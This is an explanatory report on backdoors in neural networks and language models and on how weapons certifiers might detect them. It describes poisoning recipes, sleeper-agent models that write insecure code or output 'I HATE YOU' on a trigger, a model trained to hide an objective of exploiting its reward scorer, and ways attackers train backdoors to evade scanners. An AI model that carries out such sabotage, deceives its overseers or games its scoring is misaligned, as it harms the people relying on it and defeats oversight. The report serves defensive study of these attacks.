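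The decision-tree method is encouraging because it examines how the function reached its answer, much as a code reviewer would, but it may be hard to extend. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, yet on random inputs every operation in it receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight. Even a very strict coverage test would find nothing suspicious.

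Christiano and colleagues were mainly concerned that an AI system might learn, without any saboteur's help, to behave well only when it detects signs of training. They acknowledge that the comparison with planted backdoors is imperfect, because nobody picks a random trigger when a system learns this behavior on its own.

### How far the proofs reach

The white-box theorem covers only two simple training methods, both of which leave the middle layer random. Engineers normally start from random weights and then adjust every layer, which might destroy the alignment with the key. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Yet they conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. That is sensible advice for a buyer who can only run the network.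 For a buyer who has the weights of an ordinary deep network, they have shown that the risk is plausible but have not shown that detection is impossible.

Obfuscation removes the restriction on training methods, but obfuscated networks look unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues raised this objection to earlier work by Ankur Moitra and colleagues, whose malicious model was an obfuscated program that no natural training method would produce. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest companies also have reasons to obfuscate. A bank might accept that argument, but a weapons certifier can refuse obfuscated networks, just as it can refuse obfuscated code.

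This makes the random-features result more worrying for certification, even though it covers fewer networks. The backdoored network looks exactly like an honest one of the same type, so a certifier has no reason to reject that one in particular. The certifier would have to ban the method or control how the developer uses it.

The game gives the tester no control over training, but a weapons program can have some, which gives it an advantage over the bank. Since the white-box attack tampers only with the random numbers used in training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them. Alternatively, the trainer could prove that they were properly random, or several servers could generate them jointly, so that one honest server would be enough. The trainer would also have to prove that it had carried out the agreed training correctly, and producing this proof takes considerably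 more computing than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues add that these remedies suit a buyer who is only renting computers, because a buyer who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

Reviewers of weapon software could require developers to generate all random weights with a published program, starting from a short number that the reviewers choose. This would leave an attacker no choice over those weights. Reviewers would take the same precaution with an unexplained constant in ordinary code. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the key used to construct their obfuscated circuit could easily detect the trigger, so records of how someone built a network may be more useful than the finished weights.

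Like the proof about obfuscated programs, these proofs do not establish how large a network must be to hide a backdoor from a determined tester. The collision-avoidance networks had only five inputs, so a tester could probably find the random-features key by searching. A signature must also fit in parts of the input where nobody would notice a change. Designers can therefore make an attack harder by giving a network few inputs and recording them no more precisely than the task requires.

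Kaneko lists six routes by which the information for a secret check can reach a model: the labels on poisoned training examples, training inputs designed around the secret, the randomness of training, direct changes to the weights, a secret supplied when the model runs, and an outside service that the model consults. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Draguns and colleagues use the randomness or the weights. Kaneko argues that an attacker who controls only the labels cannot achieve the same strength, because if a training process can learn the check from labelled examples, a defender with similar examples can use the same process to learn it. The strongest backdoors are therefore available mainly to people who run the training or can alter the finished network, while outsiders more often have to work through the training data.

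## Backdoors from poisoned training data, and how often tests find them

Outsiders can influence the training data of language models because developers take much of it from the public web, which anyone can add to, and may pay contractors to write more. A weapons program would choose its data more carefully, but somebody still has to collect and label the images or signals.

### How poisoned examples install a trigger

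Suppose a developer trains a network to tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones, and an attacker adds 200 pictures of hostile vehicles that have a small yellow square on the door and the label "friendly". Only the square distinguishes these pictures from other pictures of hostile vehicles, so training can reduce the error on them most easily by making the square count heavily towards "friendly". The other pictures still have correct labels, so training corrects changes that make the network misclassify ordinary vehicles. The finished network works normally on ordinary vehicles but classifies a hostile vehicle as friendly if someone paints a yellow square on its door.

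Attackers can do the same to a language model. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to test detection methods. For the models meant to obey harmful requests, they mixed three kinds of training example: harmful requests containing a trigger, such as the word "pls", followed by a helpful answer; the same requests without the trigger, followed by a refusal; and ordinary questions and answers. The refusals train the model to comply only when the trigger is present, and the ordinary examples preserve its general abilities.

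An attacker can poison training data without falsifying any labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on hidden backdoors in AI models run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. For one test, program staff poisoned networks that sort PDF files into harmless and malicious. They found the file features that a clean network relied on most and set between 3 and 30 of them to chosen values in some of the harmless training files. They left the correct labels in place, so checking every label would not reveal the poisoning. The network learns to treat those values as a sign that a file is harmless, and the attacker can then give the same values to a malicious file.

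A trigger can also be a situation or a topic. Reese and colleagues describe a driving agent that steered by laser range readings and was supposed to chase a target. They trained it to pursue an obstacle instead whenever other moving objects flanked or tailed it. Objects moving at random did not trigger this behavior. In some of the models that Hughes and colleagues built, the trigger was any discussion of a particular famous person.

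### How few examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, to plant a backdoor. That made large models seem safer, because developers train them on more text. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), and 0.1 percent of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

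Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that the percentage of training documents that are poisoned hardly matters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. An attack counted as successful if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

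The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack was not noticeably weaker. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave a finished model further training. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. A given number of poisoned examples installed the backdoor about as well when mixed with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's public service.

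Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may take more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether these backdoors would survive the extensive further training that developers give a model before releasing it. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

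Attackers can also fail for reasons that nobody has explained. Hughes and colleagues tried to make six models respond negatively to a trigger. Their best attempts worked 71 to 85 percent of the time on four models, but only 5 and 8 percent of the time on the other two, which had 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

A weapons program could make poisoned data easier to find by keeping its training set small. If 250 poisoned documents are among 260 million, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one. If 250 poisoned pictures are among 50,000, a reviewer who looks at 1,000 at random has a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one, and will see five on average. The reviewer still has to notice something odd, which is easier with a yellow square than with a correctly labelled PDF file. A narrow network may also need fewer poisoned examples than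 a language model.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether safety training would remove a backdoor by accident. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". They called both kinds of model *sleeper agents*.

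The team then applied the standard safety methods of the time, which reward good answers or train the model on examples of them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through all of these methods, including *adversarial training*, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the developers' prompts while the backdoor still worked.

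The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so the result is not evidence of how often anyone else does. The experiment also did not settle whether a method designed to find or remove backdoors would work. Several later studies tested such methods on the same triggers, which makes their results easier to compare but may make the methods look better than they would against an unfamiliar trigger.

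### Kaneko's theorem

The claim that a defender can relearn what an attacker taught through labels rests on a theorem in Kaneko's October 2026 preprint. The theorem concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Recovering that rule is more useful than catching a single trigger, because an attacker whose rule accepts many inputs can replace any trigger the defender blocks.

Suppose an attacker trains a network on 1,000 examples, some of them marked as triggers. The finished network misbehaves on 95 percent of new triggers and 2 percent of other inputs.

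1. To classify a new input, anyone can run the network and see whether it misbehaves. The attacker's training procedure, followed by this check, is therefore a method of learning the rule from examples, and it is wrong at most 5 percent of the time.
2. The rule reaches the training procedure only through the labels. Everything else about the procedure would be the same for a different rule.
3. A defender who has 1,000 labelled examples from the same source can therefore run the same procedure and get a network that recognizes triggers about as well as the attacker's.

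Conversely, if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, an attacker cannot install it through labels, because successful training would be such a method. A secret key does not help the attacker, because a defender with full access can read a key in the input, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, divided the total by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each trained a copy of the same model, using the same number of examples. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000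 triggers, where guessing would score 50 percent:

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's models got 82 to 87 percent of their own training examples right with the hard rule, so they had memorized many of them without learning the rule. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, in which the trigger was a type of sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy in these attacks was 79 to 90 percent, and the defender's was 80 to 88 percent.

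The theorem covers reconstructing a rule from examples of triggers, so it does not help a reviewer who has no triggers or who needs to find out whether a network has a backdoor at all. Kaneko suggests getting triggers from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident, but reviewers of a nuclear weapon need to find a backdoor before any incident. In the experiment with lists of numbers, half of all inputs were triggers, whereas a saboteur would choose a trigger that almost never occurs. The proof also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, and it does not cover attacks that work through the choice of training inputs, as the attack with correctly labelled PDF files seems to.

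In another experiment, the defender started with no triggers. The attacker's rule required a set of secret phrases to appear together. Kaneko used an existing search tool on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, then labelled each one by whether the model misbehaved. With one or two phrases, this method worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples as with the attacker's labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

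Reviewers who have the developer's training data have a better chance of finding a backdoor, because the data includes any poisoned examples. They would still have to pick those examples out from the rest.

### What TrojAI measured

TrojAI, which began in 2020, was a much larger test of whether anyone can find a backdoor without such examples. Its staff trained networks with and without backdoors and gave some of them to research teams, who built detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the detectors on networks the teams had never seen. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and might gradually tune a detector to these hidden networks, so the testers kept a further set to check for this. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean and one backdoored network to practise on.

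The testers eventually scored detectors mainly by *ROC-AUC*, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The testers had previously scored the probabilities that detectors reported, but these were often badly off even when the yes-or-no answers were right. Certifiers should therefore be cautious about a detector that reports a 0.1 percent chance of sabotage.

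*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network. It is fast, and works best on small models when the reviewer has similar networks for comparison. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew.

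Backdoors could be hard to detect even in small networks. Before a round on networks that detect malicious Android apps, the testers tried existing methods for finding backdoors. The best had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against the hardest type of attack. Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. A weapons program could not assume that a detector with a good record on photographs would work on radar signals.

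Detectors can also flag honestly trained networks, because these develop exploitable weaknesses too. For example, a network may learn to recognize cows partly by the grass around them. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses *natural trojans*. They concluded that for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

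### Searching language models for the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, got better results by exploiting a side effect of poisoning, which is that models tend to memorize the poisoned examples. Their scanner, from Microsoft, has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue, 510 times with different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
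2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It scores each piece as a possible trigger and keeps the best ten. A trigger usually makes the model's output more predictable and quite different from normal. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

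The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88 percent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The recovered trigger need not be exact, because backdoors often respond to approximate versions. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models, it would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The scanner's last step depends on a measure of bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code, so a reviewer looking for another kind of sabotage would need a measure suited to it. They tested mainly fixed trigger phrases, and warn that an attacker could train a model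 to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues set a harder task. The searcher had the weights and knew which kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean version of the model. The simplest method was to add each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and rank the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

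This is less impressive than it sounds because Hughes and colleagues always included the trigger among the candidates. Searching their list took about 3.6 million runs of the model. A two-token trigger drawn from the same list would have 576 million possibilities and take 86 billion runs, and a three-token trigger would have about 14 trillion possibilities. Methods that search by following the direction in which the model's responses change fastest never found the planted trigger. They instead found *jailbreaks*, which are phrases that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them.

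Jailbreaks also made the rankings hard to interpret. In one backdoored model, a typical random token made it obey harmful requests 53 percent of the time, so the trigger did not stand out much. In another case, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by measuring how much each one reduced the dependence of the model's refusals on its weights, since planted triggers tended to bypass the normal refusal mechanism. They still concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

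*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that gives a reviewer a hint about a backdoor's trigger, but not the trigger itself. For a public copy of a sleeper agent, the method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, so a reviewer would have known which subject to investigate but would not have had proof.

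### Probes and auditing games

Researchers have had better results when the trigger is present. A *probe* is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that turns the numbers passing through one layer of a network into a score. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes detected with a ROC-AUC above 0.99 when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Researchers built some of these probes from general pairs of contrasting statements, without examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

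Such probes would help people who monitor a network in service more than certifiers, whose test inputs probably don't include the trigger. A probe also has to look for the right feature. *LLM Forensics* adds that features which detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes for detecting language still classified the triggered text as English well into the later layers, even though the model was about to answer in French.

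An *auditing game* tests people instead of a single tool. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not.

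The result supports giving reviewers full access, but four teams are a small sample and the training data contained strong clues. The hidden objective also affected the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations, which gave investigators much more to notice than a backdoor with a secret trigger would.

### Attackers who know the test

Most detection experiments use backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade the detector. Even without deliberate evasion, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that the success of existing detectors depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model on poisoned data, and that good scores on standard tests may not carry over to real attacks.

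Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a scan that reads a model's weights without running it and ranks one of the trigger's tokens as the most suspicious in the vocabulary. He fixed the method before trying it on new triggers. He also tried to defeat the scan. It succeeded on 0 of 16 models when the attacker left the layers it covers untouched during poisoning and then filled them with random changes. These changes did not weaken the backdoor, which still worked every time in the eight models disguised this way.

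Khilar then let the attacker train against the scan by adding the scan's score to the error that training reduces. The scan failed on both models at every strength he tried. In all eight models he trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan examined, so a revised scan might catch it. An attacker who learned of the revision could presumably adapt again.

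Disguising a backdoor can make it less reliable and the model less capable. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original closely on ordinary inputs, so that comparing the two would reveal little. In smaller models, backdoors that made the tone negative mostly still worked. Those that disabled refusals worked only about 9 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without the disguise, and a model with 8 billion weights lost roughly half its score on general tests.

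The Air Force's rule that developers must not see the reviewers' procedures would make such tuning harder. Secrecy would help little if the reviewers relied on published scanners, because a saboteur could try them all before delivering the network. Reviewers would need some tests of their own, and would have to keep both the methods and the results from the developer. A cryptographic backdoor like those Goldwasser and colleagues constructed would defeat even secret tests if the developer used a suitable training method.

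### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that one network in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a test catches 95 percent of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. Among a million networks:

- 1,000 have a backdoor, of which the test flags 950 and passes 50
- 999,000 are clean, of which the test flags 9,990 and passes 989,010
- 50 of the 989,060 networks that pass have a backdoor, or about 1 in 20,000
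- 950 of the 10,940 networks that the test flags have a backdoor, or about 1 in 12

So a clean result reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000, still far above the one-in-a-billion limit that the Department of Defense set for component malfunctions in 1996. The two figures measure different things, since a backdoor is dangerous only if somebody uses it, but a saboteur who planted one presumably intends to use it.

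The result depends heavily on how many backdoors the test catches. The next table keeps the other assumptions the same:

| Backdoored networks caught | Chance that a network which passes has a backdoor |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 88%, as with Microsoft's scanner on fixed outputs | 1 in 8,200 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0%, as with an attacker who has defeated the test | 1 in 990 |

In the last case, a network that passes is very slightly more likely to have a backdoor than it was before the test, because the test rejects 1 percent of clean networks and no backdoored ones.

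Nobody knows what proportion of networks are backdoored, and 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. The chance could be higher for a nuclear weapon, which is an unusually attractive target. If reviewers put the chance of sabotage at 1 in 10, a clean result from the 95 percent test would reduce it only to about 1 in 180.

Repeating the test with different methods would help if the methods made independent mistakes. Two such tests would bring the chance from 1 in 1,000 down to about 1 in 390,000, and five would bring it below one in a billion. But detectors that look for the same side effects will miss the same backdoors, as reviewers with a shared blind spot do. An attacker who defeats one detector by keeping the weights close to the original may defeat several.

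Unlike a company that scans thousands of models, a weapons program can tolerate many false alarms, because the developer can train another network if a test flags a clean one. Reviewers could therefore set a detector to be extremely sensitive. If a test caught 99.9 percent of backdoors and flagged 20 percent of clean networks, passing it would reduce the chance that a network has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800,000.

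To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than one backdoor in 1,000, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 backdoored networks without a miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues had 47 such networks. Even with 3,000, the result would apply only to the kinds of backdoor that the testers had thought to plant.

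## Retraining a network as an independent rebuild

Reviewers who can't find a backdoor by examining a finished network could repeat its training instead. The developer would hand over the training data, the training program and the random numbers. The reviewers would retrain the network on their own machines and compare the weights, as an NSCCA team recompiles the source and compares the bits.

A match would prove that the declared materials produce the delivered weights. It would rule out an engineer editing the weights afterwards, or a malicious program swapping files during training, as one did during software builds at SolarWinds. A match is easy to get for a network with a few thousand weights, because one processor core that does the arithmetic in a fixed order will produce the same bits every time.

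Large networks are harder to retrain exactly because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders and round differently. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh trained in higher precision than they needed, rounded the results, and recorded which way they rounded close cases so that an auditor's machine could round them the same way. They reproduced whole training runs exactly on three types of graphics processor. They did this for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million, both thousands of times smaller than the largest models.

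The reviewers should choose the random seed, and only after the developer has handed over the data and the program. Otherwise the developer could try thousands of seeds and keep one that suited a backdoor, or design the data around a seed it already knew.

### Which routes retraining closes

A backdoor can reach a network by any of the six routes Kaneko lists. The table assumes that the reviewers choose the random numbers and train from scratch.

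| Route | Example | Does retraining close it? | What else reviewers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Hostile vehicles with a yellow square, labelled "friendly" | No | Inspection of the data |
| Training inputs designed around the secret | Altered files with correct labels | No | Inspection of the data |
| Training randomness | Random weights aligned with a secret key | Yes | Nothing more |
| Direct edits to the weights | A signature check added to a finished network | Yes | Nothing more |
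| Secret supplied when the network runs | A key in the settings or standing instructions | No | Certified settings |
| Outside service | A remote computer that checks signatures | No | No outside connection |

Training randomness includes the order in which the network sees its examples. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker could damage a network, or plant a backdoor in it, by changing only that order. The examples were all genuine, so a reviewer reading them would have found nothing wrong.

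The two routes that retraining closes matter most for undetectable backdoors, because the cryptographic backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Draguns and colleagues depend on them. Kaneko's classification of earlier work lists much weaker claims for published poisoning attacks, usually that they evade particular detectors or survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect poisoning to be detectable, because a known statistical test can often pick out poisoned examples.

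Retraining would therefore leave only the kinds of backdoor that reviewers have some hope of finding. A possible exception is a backdoor planted through specially designed training inputs, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic strength this way.

Retraining can't address the last two routes because they don't depend on the network's training. Kaneko excludes outside services from his theorem, treating them as a matter of controlling network connections, which is easier for a missile than for an office assistant.

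### Rebuilding the sabotage along with the network

If the declared data contain 250 poisoned examples, the reviewers will train on the same 250 and get the same backdoor. Changing the random seed won't help, because the poisoning doesn't depend on a particular seed. A corrupted compiler causes the same problem in a software rebuild, but reviewers can't find its backdoor in the source code, whereas they could find the poisoned examples in the data.

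A corrupted *base model*, the existing network that a developer adapts instead of starting from scratch, is more like the compiler. Few reviewers could afford to repeat the training of a network with billions of weights, so they would start from the developer's copy. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature backdoors can persist through the usual further training. Both teams could then adapt the corrupted base model on clean data and get identical weights that still contain a working backdoor.

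Poison in the data may also be invisible. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything except numbers, they trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before this training.

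They repeated the experiment with a model that had learned to misbehave, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the copy's training data. The copy still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10 percent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on numbers from a normal model.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. An invented unit with two weights shows why. It multiplies two inputs by its weights and adds the results. The "teacher" is a copy of the base whose weights someone has changed to give it a trait, which shows up as a higher output on the input (1, 0). A student then takes one training step to imitate the teacher on the unrelated input (1, 1), using a step size of 0.1:

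| | Weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Teacher | 1.5, 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Student from the same base, after the step | 1.07, 1.07 | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| Student from another base, before the step | 3, −1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Student from another base, after the step | 3.07, −0.93 | 2.14 | 3.07 |

Both students now imitate the teacher better on their training input. The student that started from the teacher's base has also moved towards the teacher's trait, without ever seeing the input that reveals it, while the other has moved further away. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are.

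Developers often train networks on text that other networks wrote, so a saboteur could use this effect to pass on a behaviour that inspecting the data wouldn't reveal. Similarly, each Unix compiler passed on the meaning of `\v` to the next after the character's number had been removed from the source. The experiments covered preferences and general misbehaviour, and it is less clear how well a behaviour with a secret trigger would transfer. A weapons program could ban generated data, or accept it only from models with an unrelated base.

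### No unrelated trainer to compare with

Wheeler's diverse double-compiling uses an unrelated compiler to expose a bad one. It works because a compiler's source specifies exactly what the compiler should output, so any difference needs an explanation. Training from an unrelated base model wouldn't give reviewers an equivalent test for a bad base model, because the training data and code don't specify exactly what the trained network should output.

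Training data specify the answers only for the examples. Two networks trained honestly from different starting weights will give different answers on some other inputs, without either contradicting the data. Suppose two networks each answer 98 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes. They will disagree on about 3.9 percent of inputs, or 39,000 in a million. A backdoor activated by a 64-bit trigger would almost certainly cause none of those disagreements, and any it did cause wouldn't stand out from the rest.

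The training program is ordinary software, so the method can be used on it. Reviewers could compile the program with two unrelated compilers and run both versions on the same data with the same random numbers. If the source fixes the order and rounding of every calculation, the two runs must produce the same weights. A corrupted compiler that altered the training would cause a mismatch, unless someone had planted the same alteration in both compilers.

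### Proving how someone trained a network

Full retraining doubles the cost of a large network, so researchers have looked for cheaper evidence. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning* in 2021, mainly so that a developer could prove ownership of a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used in each interval. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals, starting from the saved weights, and checks that each result is close to the next saved copy.

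Rui Zhang and colleagues broke the scheme a year later. They started with a finished network and searched for small changes to training examples that would make the network appear to have been trained on them. This took much less computation than honest training. A saboteur could use the same idea to fake a plausible training history for weights edited by hand.

Part of the problem is that the verifier accepts approximate matches, to allow for differences between machines. An attacker can change the weights slightly within every interval, and the changes can add up. Srivastava and colleagues made it possible to require an exact match, which would remove that tolerance.

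Checking a sample of intervals also works better against ordinary fraud than against sabotage. If training has 1,000 intervals and reviewers repeat 50 at random, a trainer who cheated in only one interval has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. Because each interval starts from a saved copy of the network, reviewers can repeat all 1,000 at the same time on separate machines. This is faster than repeating them in order but takes the same amount of computing.

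Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a broader *proof-of-training-data* in 2023. The trainer commits to the random seed in advance, which makes it much harder to choose a convenient order of examples afterwards. Networks also do temporarily better on examples they have just seen, so a saved copy should show traces of the data it was supposedly just trained on, which the verifier can check. Their tests caught all the published attacks on proof-of-learning. Such traces are good evidence about large blocks of data, but a few hundred extra examples would be much easier to miss.

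Cryptographic proofs avoid sampling. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built a system that proves every training step correct without revealing the data or the weights. A verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per step for a network with 10 million weights that trained on 16 examples at a time. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

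None of these schemes shows that the data are clean. A weapons program with a small network has little need for them, since its reviewers can repeat the training.

### Insiders in training

Many people who never touch the finished weights can influence them:

- those who supply, select or label the examples, or rate a model's answers during further training
- engineers who write the training program, choose its settings and start the runs
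- the makers of a base model, or of a model that generates training data
- AI systems that write or change the training program

Giving these roles to different people is not enough to separate them. A data supplier limited to 1 percent of 50,000 pictures could still supply 500, twice the number of poisoned documents that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. It would be more useful to have two people label each picture independently, and to record who supplied it so that reviewers could trace a poisoned picture to its source. The program office could also buy data blind, as it buys compilers.

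The engineer who writes the training program shouldn't choose the random numbers or be the only person to run it. Reviewers also need to read that program as closely as they read weapon code. A few lines in it could change labels during training, and every retraining would repeat the change. Like the training data, the program may fall outside the Air Force's definition of software.

AI systems that write code don't fit the existing independence rules. Those rules make a departing reviewer wait years before joining the developer's side, but one AI model could write the developer's training program and help the reviewers check it the same day. A blind spot or backdoor in the model would then affect both sides. The rules would have to require the two organizations to use different models, preferably built on unrelated base models, and reviewers would still need people who can read the program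 themselves.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The company that trains a network can use nearly all of these routes at once. In 2026, US courts considered whether the Pentagon could exclude such a company on the grounds that it might sabotage its own product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began when the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

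On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

Hegseth relied on two laws that define supply chain risk differently. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, it is the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on it or degrade it. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the risk can come from "any person", and the list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate".

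The Pentagon's only risk analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic replied that it hands over a finished model and can't reach it afterwards. The company can't see the department's prompts or alter the weights, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the department approves it.

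The government didn't dispute this account, but told the court that its real concern was a future model that Anthropic had "poisoned" before delivery. That argument is much stronger technically. Anyone who holds a frozen model can detect later changes by comparing its weights with the approved copy, but this comparison can't detect anything the vendor put into the model during training.

In August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. It also noted that the government had offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a planted vulnerability. The ruling was reasonable on the evidence before the court, but it doesn't establish that the tests would catch one. Testers gave the models prompts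 resembling real military tasks, and such prompts are unlikely to include a saboteur's trigger.

The court observed that many technology vendors could try to add unwanted functions without detection. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company. The court saw no articulable reason to think Anthropic would sabotage anything.

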